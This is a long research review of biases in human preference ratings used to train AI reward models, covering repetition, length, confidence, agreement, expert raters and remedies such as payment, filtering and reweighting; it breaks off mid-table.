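Evidence is mixed on whether people's backgrounds predict the tone they prefer. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human an AI answer sounds by using a language model to estimate whether the text was more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". PRISM's participants tended to prefer the less human-sounding answers. This preference didn't differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with AI, but the paper doesn't list country among the factors it tested.

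*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined what people say they want and found that their answers were most consistently related to gender, education and cultural region. For example, people with a postgraduate degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness. Studies of what people choose can find something different without contradicting these results, because people don't always choose what they say they want. Kirk and colleagues found that the qualities participants called important in a survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

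An experiment by Schimmelpfennig's team suggests that the same human-like chatbot design can increase trust in one country and reduce it in another. The team gave each of 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of a chatbot. Some versions were warm and asked friendly follow-up questions, and some had a human name, used emojis and wrote informally. The country-by-country comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, so the direction of the effect in any one country is uncertain. On average, people did not find the most human-like version more intelligent or competent than the least human-like one.

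What people expect of a reply also depends on the relationship between the speakers. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, had people from eight countries choose the most suitable reply in conversations between friends, relatives and colleagues. Dutch participants favoured directness, Japanese participants favoured politeness, and Indian participants expected more expressions of gratitude at work than within the family. The study had only three participants per country, far too few to represent national preferences. But if the Indian pattern is real, an Indian rater's view of a chatbot's manners may depend on whether it seems more like a colleague or a relative.

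### Which cues have support outside the West?

There is good evidence that the repetition effect holds outside Europe and North America. It appeared among both moderators and the public in India and the Philippines, and the remedy that worked in the West also worked there. A company should expect raters in Manila to share this bias, and probably raters in Nairobi too, though these studies don't cover Africa. Other kinds of fluency lack this support. The main experiments on plain wording tested only American students and online volunteers, so they don't show whether other people respond the same way.

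The evidence on agreement is modest and mostly indirect. People in many countries put their own judgment first, and AI models that invalidated their users scored lower in a sample that included Indians and Nigerians. The habit of favouring agreement probably exists in most places, though its strength could vary.

The evidence that raters outside Europe and North America prefer longer answers is weak. Longer answers scored higher in PRISM, a dataset from Kirk and colleagues, but the sample skewed towards Britain and the United States, and raters may have preferred the extra content rather than the length itself. Estimating the effect separately for each region in PRISM could answer at least part of the question.

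Among the cues that matter most for AI answers, confidence has the weakest evidence from outside Europe and North America. Studies of hedging and advice suggest that countries may differ, but they don't measure how raters respond to a confident tone. A direct test would use questions with known answers and have native speakers write a confident and a hesitant version of each answer in, for example, Japanese, Hindi and English. Other native speakers would rate how sure each version sounds before raters judge the answers. Researchers could then tell whether raters in Tokyo care less about confidence, or care just as much but recognize it in different wording.

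## Are experts less affected?

"Expert" can mean several things. A food scientist who compares the two steak answers has an advantage over most raters because she knows that searing doesn't hold in the juices. A chemist who has never read about searing might still notice a flaw in answer A's explanation. A clever person with no scientific training might distrust an answer because it sounds so smooth, and someone who has rated thousands of answers might have learned to check the facts first.

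Some kinds of expertise protect raters more than others. People are harder to mislead about a fact they know, and padding impresses them less when they know the field. Intelligence makes little difference to the effect of repetition. There is no good evidence that any kind of expertise weakens the preference for agreement, and in one comparison scientists showed it more strongly than students.

### Knowing the answer

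In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer whether or not participants had the relevant knowledge. This contradicted psychologists' earlier assumption that repetition influences only people who don't know whether a statement is true. Under that assumption, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean shouldn't start to believe that the Atlantic is after reading it twice.

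Fazio's team explained this with a model in which people first respond to how easy a statement feels to process. If it feels easy, they call it true without searching their memory. Otherwise, they search for relevant knowledge and guess if they find none. In the rival model, people search their memory first. They answer correctly if the search succeeds, and if it fails, they rely on how easy the statement feels, or guess.

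Let K be the chance that the search succeeds, F the chance that the statement feels easy enough to accept, and G the chance that a guess is "true". The chance that someone calls a false statement true is then:

Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

Suppose that K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. If ease comes first, repetition raises the share of people who accept the falsehood from 14.5% to 24%. If knowledge comes first, it rises only from 5.5% to 6%. The models predict identical results for true statements, because ease and knowledge both lead to the answer "true", whichever comes first. Their predictions are also identical for statements nobody knows anything about. To tell the models apart, researchers therefore need falsehoods that people firmly know to be false.

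The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer dispute what this proves. Fazio's version of the knowledge-first model assumed that people recognise a falsehood as readily as a truth. But "Glider is an airplane without an engine" matches what a knowledgeable reader remembers, while the same sentence about helicopters requires the reader to recall gliders and then notice the conflict. Once Shechter and Klauer allowed for this difference, the two models explained seven earlier datasets about equally well. Many of the "known" falsehoods in the 2015 research may also not have been very well known, since a falsehood counted as known if 60% of a separate group got it right.

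Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments, with 324 people in all, to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 people online rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements true or false. Some of the false statements were plausible and others were clearly implausible. Repetition had less effect on the implausible falsehoods (*d* = 0.17) than on the plausible ones (0.25) or the truths (0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the ease-first model fitted them poorly.

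In the second experiment, 126 students in Germany saw a hint before each statement. Some hints were useful, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", and others were about something unrelated. The useful hints made students much better at telling truths from falsehoods but didn't reliably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though by the researchers' own test neither model fitted well. Both models also predicted that repetition would affect false statements more than true ones, but it affected true ones more.

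The evidence for the knowledge-first model is therefore stronger than it was in 2015, but not conclusive. Even in the first experiment, repetition had a small effect on the implausible falsehoods, so knowledge seems to weaken its influence without removing it.

Raters may find it easier to use their knowledge than these participants did. Shechter and Klauer argue that people recognise a falsehood more easily when they see the true version beside it, as raters can when they compare two answers. This won't help when both answers make the same mistake.

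### Intelligence and practice

More intelligent people may question their first impressions more, which would weaken the effect of repetition, but they may also take in and remember more of what they read, which would strengthen it. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues tested both possibilities in seven studies with 2,196 psychology students and online workers (*Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*). Depending on the study, participants took intelligence tests, answered questions about how much they trusted their intuition, or solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Repetition made statements seem truer in all seven studies, but none of these measures consistently predicted who was more affected.

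Any link with intelligence is probably weak. The three studies that measured it had 606 participants between them, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.11. But participants in the first study judged only 20 statements each, too few to measure accurately how much repetition affected any one person, and that noise can hide a real link. People in the larger database of individual answers did differ a good deal in how much repetition affected them, but intelligence and thinking style don't seem to explain those differences.

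Cleverness may help more against a confident tone, since people who do well on such puzzles tend to distrust very confident forecasters.

Practice at judging text doesn't guarantee protection from these biases. Repetition affected professional content moderators about as much as the public, and professional essay raters gave length more weight than trainee teachers did. People who judge text for a living get better at whatever they are rewarded for, which may be speed or following a marking scheme.

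### Seeing through irrelevant science

People who know a field well seem to resist padding that draws on it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments published in 2008, in which Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant brain facts to explanations of human behaviour. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes how the team tested separate groups, starting with 81 novices. The brain facts made circular explanations more satisfying to the novices but didn't improve their opinion of the good ones, according to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*. Students in an introductory neuroscience class responded the same way.

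The experts in the 2008 experiments were not fooled by the irrelevant neuroscience. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that experts in the team's follow-up study thought it made good explanations worse, presumably because they could see that it explained nothing and considered it clutter.

The students, who knew a little neuroscience, were as easily impressed as people who knew none. Similarly, one chemistry course might not stop a rater from being impressed by irrelevant chemistry in answer A. This matters to companies that recruit raters by their qualifications.

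The padding in these experiments was deliberately irrelevant. Experts may find it harder to dismiss accurate, on-topic material that the user doesn't need.

### When scientists dislike the result

Experts usually have opinions about their field. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) tested whether such opinions affect how they judge evidence. Mahoney invited 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology to assess a short paper describing an invented experiment. The experiment examined whether rewarding children for schoolwork makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Critics argued that it does, while behaviourists often recommended such rewards.

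All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney varied the results. Some reviewers saw results that favoured rewards, and others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so the results counted against rewards. Another group saw no results and believed the author was still preparing them. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The last column concerns an accidental error in the paper, which mentioned eight children divided into groups of three.

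| Results in the paper | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish | Reviewers who noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For rewards | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Against rewards | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| None | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |

The reviewers rated the same methods much lower when they led to an unwelcome result. The paper with favourable results did about as well on contribution and publication as the paper with no results, so the reviewers seem to have punished disagreement more than they rewarded agreement. Americans who discussed policy with different versions of a chatbot showed a similar pattern.

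The groups were small: the percentages for noticing the error represent 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. The difference in ratings of the methods barely reached statistical significance. Reviewers who read the same version also disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance, they scored 0.03 for the methods and 0.30 for the recommendation, though they had expected about 0.7 for both. Experts can therefore disagree with one another and still share a bias.

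A much larger experiment supports the finding that a study's conclusion can affect how many errors experts notice in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods lower scores. The experiment didn't test the effect of prior beliefs, because the reviewers may have had no opinion on the treatment and found a positive result more interesting.

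Jonathan Koehler (1993) compared experts with opposite beliefs, in a study described in the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). He sent 195 parapsychologists, who study phenomena such as telepathy, and 131 sceptics a report of an invented telepathy experiment. The experiment's methods were either good or poor, and most of the reports gave positive or negative results. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results matched their beliefs. The tendency looked somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but this difference could be due to chance.

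Koehler also found that the preference for agreement was larger among scientists with stronger beliefs. This is a reason to doubt that expertise removes the preference, since specialists probably have firmer opinions about their subject than other people do.

Some of this may be reasonable, as it may be for the rater who doubts a chatbot's surprising answer. A sceptic has good reason to suspect a mistake in an experiment that seems to prove telepathy. But an arithmetical error is just as much an error in a paper whose conclusion the reader likes.

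None of these experiments compared experts with laypeople, but Doebel and Hassani (2023) did in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*. They asked undergraduates and psychological scientists to evaluate invented findings. Both groups recognised weak evidence in correlational studies, but only graduate students and faculty recognised it in experiments. Yet beliefs about the hypothesis influenced the scientists' evaluations more than the undergraduates'. This is a conference poster whose abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how large the difference was. But it suggests that training can make people better at recognising weak evidence while also increasing the influence of their beliefs.

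### Do beliefs shape what researchers find?

Experts' beliefs might also affect their analyses. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined 71 teams (158 researchers) that had been given the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects on support than teams against it. The estimated gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all results. Five choices about how to set up the analysis accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

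This finding may not be robust. The average results of the opposing teams differed little until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for other characteristics, chiefly the researchers' disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but traced the result to what they consider a coding error, which in effect left out 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted it. When they put these estimates back, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau stand by their conclusions in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) and note that they acknowledged the small sample from the start.

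An effect that depends on how researchers treat four teams is weak evidence either way. There is more direct evidence that ideology affects how experts judge other people's work. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which Norwegian researchers evaluated an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups, and rated the same research design more highly when the conclusion supported left-liberal views. Rating AI answers is more like evaluating a study than analysing a dataset.

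### Experts and crowd workers on the same AI answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared two groups of raters on the same kind of AI answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in 12 ways each. Some answers were correct, while others contained planted factual errors or the language mistakes of someone learning English. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

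The crowd consisted of 377 American online workers with good records, who made 5,280 comparisons. The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who made 200. They weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions, and they spent about two minutes on each comparison.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into scores using the Elo system from chess, in which players start at 1,000 points and gain or lose points with each game. An answer with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%, counting a tie as half a win.

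| Type of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

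The steak example resembles a choice between a long answer with major errors and a short correct one. The crowd's scores imply that the long answer would win about 58% of the time, while the experts' scores imply that the short one would win about 69% of the time.

The experts also gave factual errors more weight relative to grammar than the crowd did. Averaged over long and short answers, the experts scored answers with several major factual errors 234 points lower and answers with grammatical mistakes 114 points lower. The crowd scored them 50 points lower for factual errors and 63 for grammatical mistakes. Even when asked about accuracy alone, the crowd gave short answers with major errors almost the same score as short correct answers (955 and 963).

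The experts still preferred long answers. Among correct answers, the long version would beat the short one about 68% of the time with the experts and 67% with the crowd. Wu and Aji conclude from the raters' individual choices that the experts had the weakest bias towards length, but the Elo scores don't show this. Averaged over all six types, a long answer gained 154 Elo points with the experts and 92 with the crowd. The experts also preferred long answers more strongly than the crowd did when rating helpfulness alone.

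This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the longer answers probably contained more useful advice and the experts may have been better at noticing it. But Wu and Aji didn't test how the experts would respond to pure padding.

The experts tended to favour whichever answer came second. Their scores are also imprecise, because some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. The groups differed enough in how they treated major errors for that difference to be taken seriously. Smaller differences, such as in how much they favoured length, may be due to chance.

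It is also unclear why the experts did better. They may have known more, or they may have taken more care over ten comparisons than a crowd worker takes over a routine online job. The interface let workers submit a choice after only 20 seconds. If care made the difference, a company could get much of the benefit by giving ordinary raters more time.

The planted errors were also easier to spot than many real ones. Someone with a master's degree in any subject doesn't need specialist knowledge to reject the claim that ten cups of coffee cure stress. Today's models make fewer mistakes of this kind, and specialist knowledge should matter more for subtler ones, such as a wrong drug interaction in an otherwise excellent answer.

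### Why agreement is different

People rely on tone, padding and familiarity mainly when they have little else to go on, so these cues should have less influence on people who know more about the subject. The evidence for this is good for irrelevant padding, reasonable for repetition and indirect for confidence. The evidence on confidence is that a confident stranger had less influence on people who were sure of their own estimates, as experts more often are.

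Agreement doesn't lose influence in this way, because raters judge agreement by comparing an answer with what they know. The more an expert knows, the more an answer can contradict. On settled questions, this makes experts better raters. A food scientist who marks down every answer that disagrees with her about searing will be right nearly every time.

Favoring answers one agrees with can do harm on questions where experts disagree or a whole field is mistaken. Suppose two answers take opposite sides of such a question, and each contains one error. If a reviewer independently notices errors at the rates Mahoney found, 71% in unwelcome work and 25% in welcome work, they will see only the error in the unwelcome answer about 54% of the time, and only the error in the welcome answer about 7% of the time. The figures come from a very small study, but the example shows how someone can point to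 a real flaw in every answer they reject and still be biased.

Such a bias would be hard for a company to detect, because a reviewer who rejects an answer for a real error can give a good reason, which may be harder for one who rejects it for its tone. Hiring more experts from the same school of thought wouldn't help, because they would tend to find and miss the same errors. If Mahoney's behaviourists had been rating AI answers, they would probably have trained a chatbot to say that rewards don't spoil children's interest in learning.

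## Can instructions, feedback or payment remove the effects?

Nearly all raters can share a preference that still depends on how they do the job. Suppose a company recruits three separate groups, and most raters in each prefer answer A about the steak. The company then asks everyone to look up whether searing keeps the juices in before choosing, and most switch to B. The preference for A was stable across groups but changed with the task. If most raters still chose A after checking, or with money at stake, the preference would be more stable, and the company couldn't remove it by rewriting the instructions.

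A remedy also has to suit the conditions raters work in. They judge many pairs of answers quickly, and often nobody has established which answer is right. Several remedies that work in a laboratory rely on an experimenter who already knows the right answer.

### Judging accuracy first

The best-supported remedy is to have people judge whether a claim is true when they first see it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims about invented brands in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*. In their first experiment, 527 people, nearly all native German speakers, read 60 claims. Some claims were labelled "Advertising", some were labelled "Study", and some had no label. After a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer, and neither the labels nor the share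 of claims that were advertising (20% or 60%) made a reliable difference.

In the second experiment, another 519 people judged the truth of each claim when they first read it. Their later ratings of repeated and new claims did not reliably differ. Claims that had carried the advertising label now scored slightly lower, perhaps because people sometimes remembered doubting them. Bell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to reading or judging, but the randomised trial with content moderators had a similar result. The protection fades, and in one experiment that Bell and colleagues cite, it was gone after a week.

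Judging accuracy fits a rater's job well, since it takes seconds and doesn't require knowing the answer. In these experiments, it stopped repetition from adding to belief, but it gave people no new knowledge. The brands didn't exist, so nobody could have been well informed about them.

Asking raters about only one quality also seems to do little to reduce the effects of other cues. Wu and Aji's crowd workers barely lowered their ratings of short answers with major errors, even when asked only about accuracy. Deans-Browne's participants favoured their own side even when asked only about the evidence.

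### Warnings

Vague warnings do little to stop people from judging repeated statements true more often than new ones. *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021) reports an experiment in which everyone was told that half the statements they were about to see were false. They still called 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. Stronger warnings can do more. Bell and colleagues describe one experiment in which the effect was much smaller among people told that a large share of the statements were false, and another in which people told that all of them were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood.

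Labels on single claims follow the same pattern. In research that Ye and colleagues cite, labeling a claim "false" eliminated the effect of repetition, but noting that fact-checkers disputed it did not. This is of limited use to a company collecting ratings, because it would have less need of raters if it already knew which claims were false.

A company could instead warn raters about the cue, for example by telling them not to choose an answer just because it is long. But raters don't know how much the cue has influenced them. *Reactance to Transgressors*, a paper on why authorities sometimes punish people more harshly than expected, summarises earlier research in which people who noticed a possible bias tried to correct for it and often went too far. If the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and raters choose it in 70, a warning that brings them down to 50 leaves them as far from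 the right number as before.

### Paying for accuracy

If people use shortcuts because they see no reason to make an effort, paying them for correct answers should help. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this with 321 people on a university campus. Each person saw 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, then judged those and 60 new ones. One group gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, for a maximum of €12. A second group had half those stakes, and a third received only a flat fee.

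The best-paid group took longer over each statement than the unpaid group (4.2 seconds against 3.8) but got no more of them right (52.1% against 52.5%). In an unplanned comparison, the effect of repetition was 12.1 percentage points with payment and 13.4 without, a trivial difference even if it is real. Participants knew little about the statements and had switched off their phones, so extra effort could hardly help them. Payment might help raters who can look things up by making it worth their time, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

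People can also overlook mistakes they have the knowledge to spot. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though they know it was Noah's Ark. In one experiment from *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 298 students received no, low or high payment for correct answers. On average, they answered 7.7 of 20 such questions as if nothing were wrong, and payment did not prevent these errors. A rater who misses an error in a smooth answer makes a similar mistake.

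Payment has a clearer effect on agreement, though still a limited one. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, gave 1,344 American liberals and conservatives 20 short claims based on social science that few people would have known, half of them altered to contradict the evidence. In the first of three studies, people believed claims that suited their politics more often than claims that didn't. Gaining or losing 10 cents per claim, depending on their accuracy, reduced this gap by about a third.

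In the second study, the stakes were 15 times higher, yet the gap shrank by only 22%. Without payment, people believed 51% of the false claims that suited their side and 20% of those that suited the other. With $1.50 at stake on each answer, the figures were 45% and 22.5%. In the third study, people could call a claim false at no risk if they were unsure, and much of the gap remained. Stein and colleagues conclude that some people say what they would like to be true and stop when it costs them money, but that most of the difference is sincere belief. A bonus gives people no reason to abandon a belief they think is correct.

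In the first study in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015), 101 people read short reports of invented research. Some reports supported morally offensive hypotheses, such as the claim that men are more successful than women because they have greater mental abilities. People rated these reports lower than neutral ones on all five scales, including how well the researchers had done the study (*d* between 0.22 and 0.38).

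In the second study, half of the 141 students were promised extra money if their ratings matched those of an expert panel, which did not exist. The promise did not detectably reduce the bias, but it raised ratings on three of the five scales, for both offensive and neutral reports.

This is weaker evidence against payment than it sounds. The second study found a clear bias on only one scale, plausibility, so payment had little bias to remove. On that scale, the neutral reports scored 0.33 points higher in the unpaid group and 0.19 points higher in the group expecting a reward. With about 70 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real reduction of that size. The bias may also partly be ordinary doubt about less credible hypotheses. A test group found one of the neutral hypotheses, that regular breakfasts help people keep a healthy weight, far more credible than any of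 the others.

Raters already work for pay, so the company could easily add a bonus for correct answers, but it would need to know which answers are correct. It could mix in test questions with known answers. On all other questions, it could only reward raters for agreeing with each other, which might make a shared bias worse. If 60% of raters choose answer A about the steak, a rater who thinks B is better has a 60% chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague by choosing A, but only a 40% chance by choosing B.

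### Feedback, reference answers and guidelines

Feedback led people to judge advisers mainly by their accuracy, but raters seldom find out which answer was right. A company could instead show them a reference answer, such as a food scientist's statement that searing doesn't hold in the juices. This should settle the steak question for most raters, whatever the tone of answers A and B. But somebody has to write the reference, many questions have no single right answer, and any mistake in the reference will mislead every rater who trusts it.

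Feedback on a few test questions would be cheaper, provided that raters applied what they learned to other questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied something similar with a simple driving game. People compared two short drives in which a car lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. They might prefer the drive with more points so far or the one with better decisions, and the researchers tried to steer them towards one standard or the other.

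Training people in a standard brought their choices close to it. Rewording the question also helped, but reliably only for some standards in some settings. In a follow-up, people had to learn a standard and then apply it in a new setting. Training in one of the standards no longer had any effect there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the procedure was too tiring.

So instructions can change what people choose, but the driving game doesn't show that guidelines would reduce a taste for long, assertive or agreeable text. A drive has no tone, and the researchers chose which standard counted as right. The evidence on written answers is indirect and not very encouraging. Hosking's raters had a checklist of errors and still missed most of the mistakes in assertive answers. The study had no comparison group without a checklist, so we can't tell whether the checklist helped.

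A direct trial would randomly give each rater one of three instructions: a general request to pick the better answer, a checklist, or a requirement to paste in a source for the main claim. All raters would judge pairs of answers in which the experimenters varied length, confidence or agreement but kept the facts the same. Requiring a source seems the most promising because only it brings in new information, but it is also the slowest.

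### Removing suspect ratings

A company can also correct the data instead of trying to change how its raters judge. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many ratings are real preferences. They distinguish between raters who have no opinion, those who make one up on the spot, and those who misunderstand the task.

The researchers looked for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once in the PRISM dataset. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no opinion and 14 reflected an opinion made up on the spot. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency.

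The finding about harm comes from another dataset, in which about 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. For each rater, the team calculated:

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance of a random set of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores were no more alike within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, than across themes. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent half makes the majority verdicts stricter.

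One reason to be careful with the result that this flips 18.6% of the verdicts is that the measure can penalise good judgment. If a mild question about knives and a request for bomb instructions belong to the same theme, a rater who scores them 5 and 100 will look inconsistent, while one who scores everything about weapons at 90 will look reliable.

Second, the 18.6% figure may combine two counts. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the team used only the more consistent raters, and on 11 when it used only the less consistent ones. Those 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent raters changes the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

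Filtering is practical. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5 to 8% of their items twice, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. But filtering requires knowing who gave each rating, and *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for length and formatting bias, notes that few public datasets include this information. It is not yet known whether filtering produces a better reward model.

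Filtering out inconsistent raters would not remove a bias that a rater applies consistently. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass the filter, and removing the others could even raise the average preference for length.

### Adjusting how rational each judgment is assumed to be

Instead of deleting ratings, a company can count some of them for less. The usual model of a rater's choice includes a rationality parameter, written β:

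chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

If β is 0, the rater chooses at random. When one answer scores one point higher than the other, the rater picks it about 73% of the time if β is 1 and about 95% of the time if β is 3. Developers normally use one value of β for every rating, which treats all raters as equally reliable on all questions.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a paper from May 2026 by Tiffany Horter and colleagues, gives each rating its own β. An AI judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a bias. Then:

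β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a rating starts to lose influence, and *k* sets how sharply it does so. With θ at 0.5 and *k* at 10, a choice the judge rates 20% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.95, and one rated 80% likely gets 0.05. The reward model treats a choice with such a low β as close to random and learns little from it. At the start of training, three such choices for the wrong answer would have less influence than one trusted choice for the right answer.

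Horter's team tested this on questions written to provoke known errors of reasoning, such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a bad plan because they have already spent money on it. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The team simulated raters who chose the biased answer at least half the time, trained a chatbot on their choices, and measured how often it gave the correct answer. Before training, the chatbot was right 42.4% of the time on the larger of two datasets.

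| Simulated choices of the biased answer | Correct after ordinary training | Correct with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement is large, and the method barely changed the model's performance on a separate test of truthfulness. But no human raters took part, and the method depends on how well the judge detects each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for 21 types that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most for four types on which the judge did little better than chance.

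Length, tone and agreement would probably be harder to judge than these textbook errors. The judge would have to decide whether a rater chose a long answer because it was long or because it was complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that AI judges also favor longer answers.

### Correcting for length

The same paper shows that correcting directly for one cue can make a reward model less accurate. It reports that an AI annotator told to prefer longer answers would reproduce about 57% of human choices in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so raters do lean towards length. But when researchers balanced the training data for length, the reward model predicted human preferences less well overall, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favour the longer answer. Some of those raters presumably had good reason to want more detail, and the correction removed that preference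 along with the bias.

A more selective approach is to find individual ratings that push a reward model towards length or flattery. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) did this in Anthropic's dataset by estimating how much each rating contributed to a fault in the trained model. Among the 100 ratings with the strongest signs of length bias, the answer the rater chose often contained factual errors, and the rejected one was relatively more accurate. These errors are better evidence of a rating mistake than length alone, but they come from only the most extreme cases.

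### Do raters change during the job?

Raters' habits may vary with working conditions, though all these corrections treat them as fixed. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, last revised in September 2026, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and without reservation. If so, part of raters' preference for affirming answers would come from strain, and better support or shorter shifts might reduce it.

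The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but contains no measurements of raters. In its worked example, which uses invented numbers, 20% of ratings happen under strain, and strain makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win, which raises that answer's overall win rate by 3 points. The evidence that this kind of work is distressing comes mostly from content moderation.

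The planned pilot would compare the emotional style of a model's answers at three stages of its training, so it wouldn't measure raters either. To test the main prediction, that the preference grows with exposure, researchers would need companies' internal records or an experiment with raters.

### Which remedies change the rater?

Filtering, reweighting and length corrections change what a reward model learns from raters without changing how the raters choose. The next group of raters will have the same preference, so the company will have to correct their ratings too. Only remedies that change the raters' choices can show whether the preference is a stable feature of people.

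The effect of repetition is widespread but easy to remove for a few days. People trust confident speakers less when they learn who was right. The effect of agreement is the hardest to remove. It largely persists despite payment and direct requests to judge only the evidence, though feedback helps people choose an accurate adviser over an agreeable one. For length bias, the remedies that have shown results are applied to the data. Companies could most easily use guidelines, checklists and compulsory fact-checking, and these tools most need a controlled trial with raters of written answers.

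## What happens when many separate groups of raters share a small preference?

A preference for confident or agreeable answers that shifts about ten votes in a hundred can decide most majority votes in a large group of raters. A second group with the same preference will usually reach the same verdict. Training on those verdicts can then make a model give the slightly preferred kind of answer almost every time. The size of this effect in practice depends on whether raters share the preference, what the company tells them to look for, and how much of the judging is still done by people.

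### Adding style to the usual model of choice

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As noted earlier, only the difference between two answers' scores matters. To separate content from style, we can split that difference into two parts:

P(A preferred) = σ(Δq + βΔs)

Δq is the quality gap, which is negative if A is the worse answer. Δs is the style gap, such as how much surer A sounds than B, and β is the rater's taste for that style. (This β is not the rationality parameter from the previous section.) The Greek letter σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

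σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose answer A about the steak is slightly worse than B, with Δq = −0.2. Raters who don't care about style choose A σ(−0.2), or 45%, of the time. Now suppose every rater also gives A a bonus of βΔs = 0.5 for sounding sure. The sum is 0.3, so A wins σ(0.3), or 57%, of single votes.

The table shows how often A wins a majority. In the last column, half of all potential raters give A the bonus of 0.5 and the other half mark it down by 0.5, so their tastes average to zero.

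| Number of raters | All share the taste | Tastes average to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 45% |
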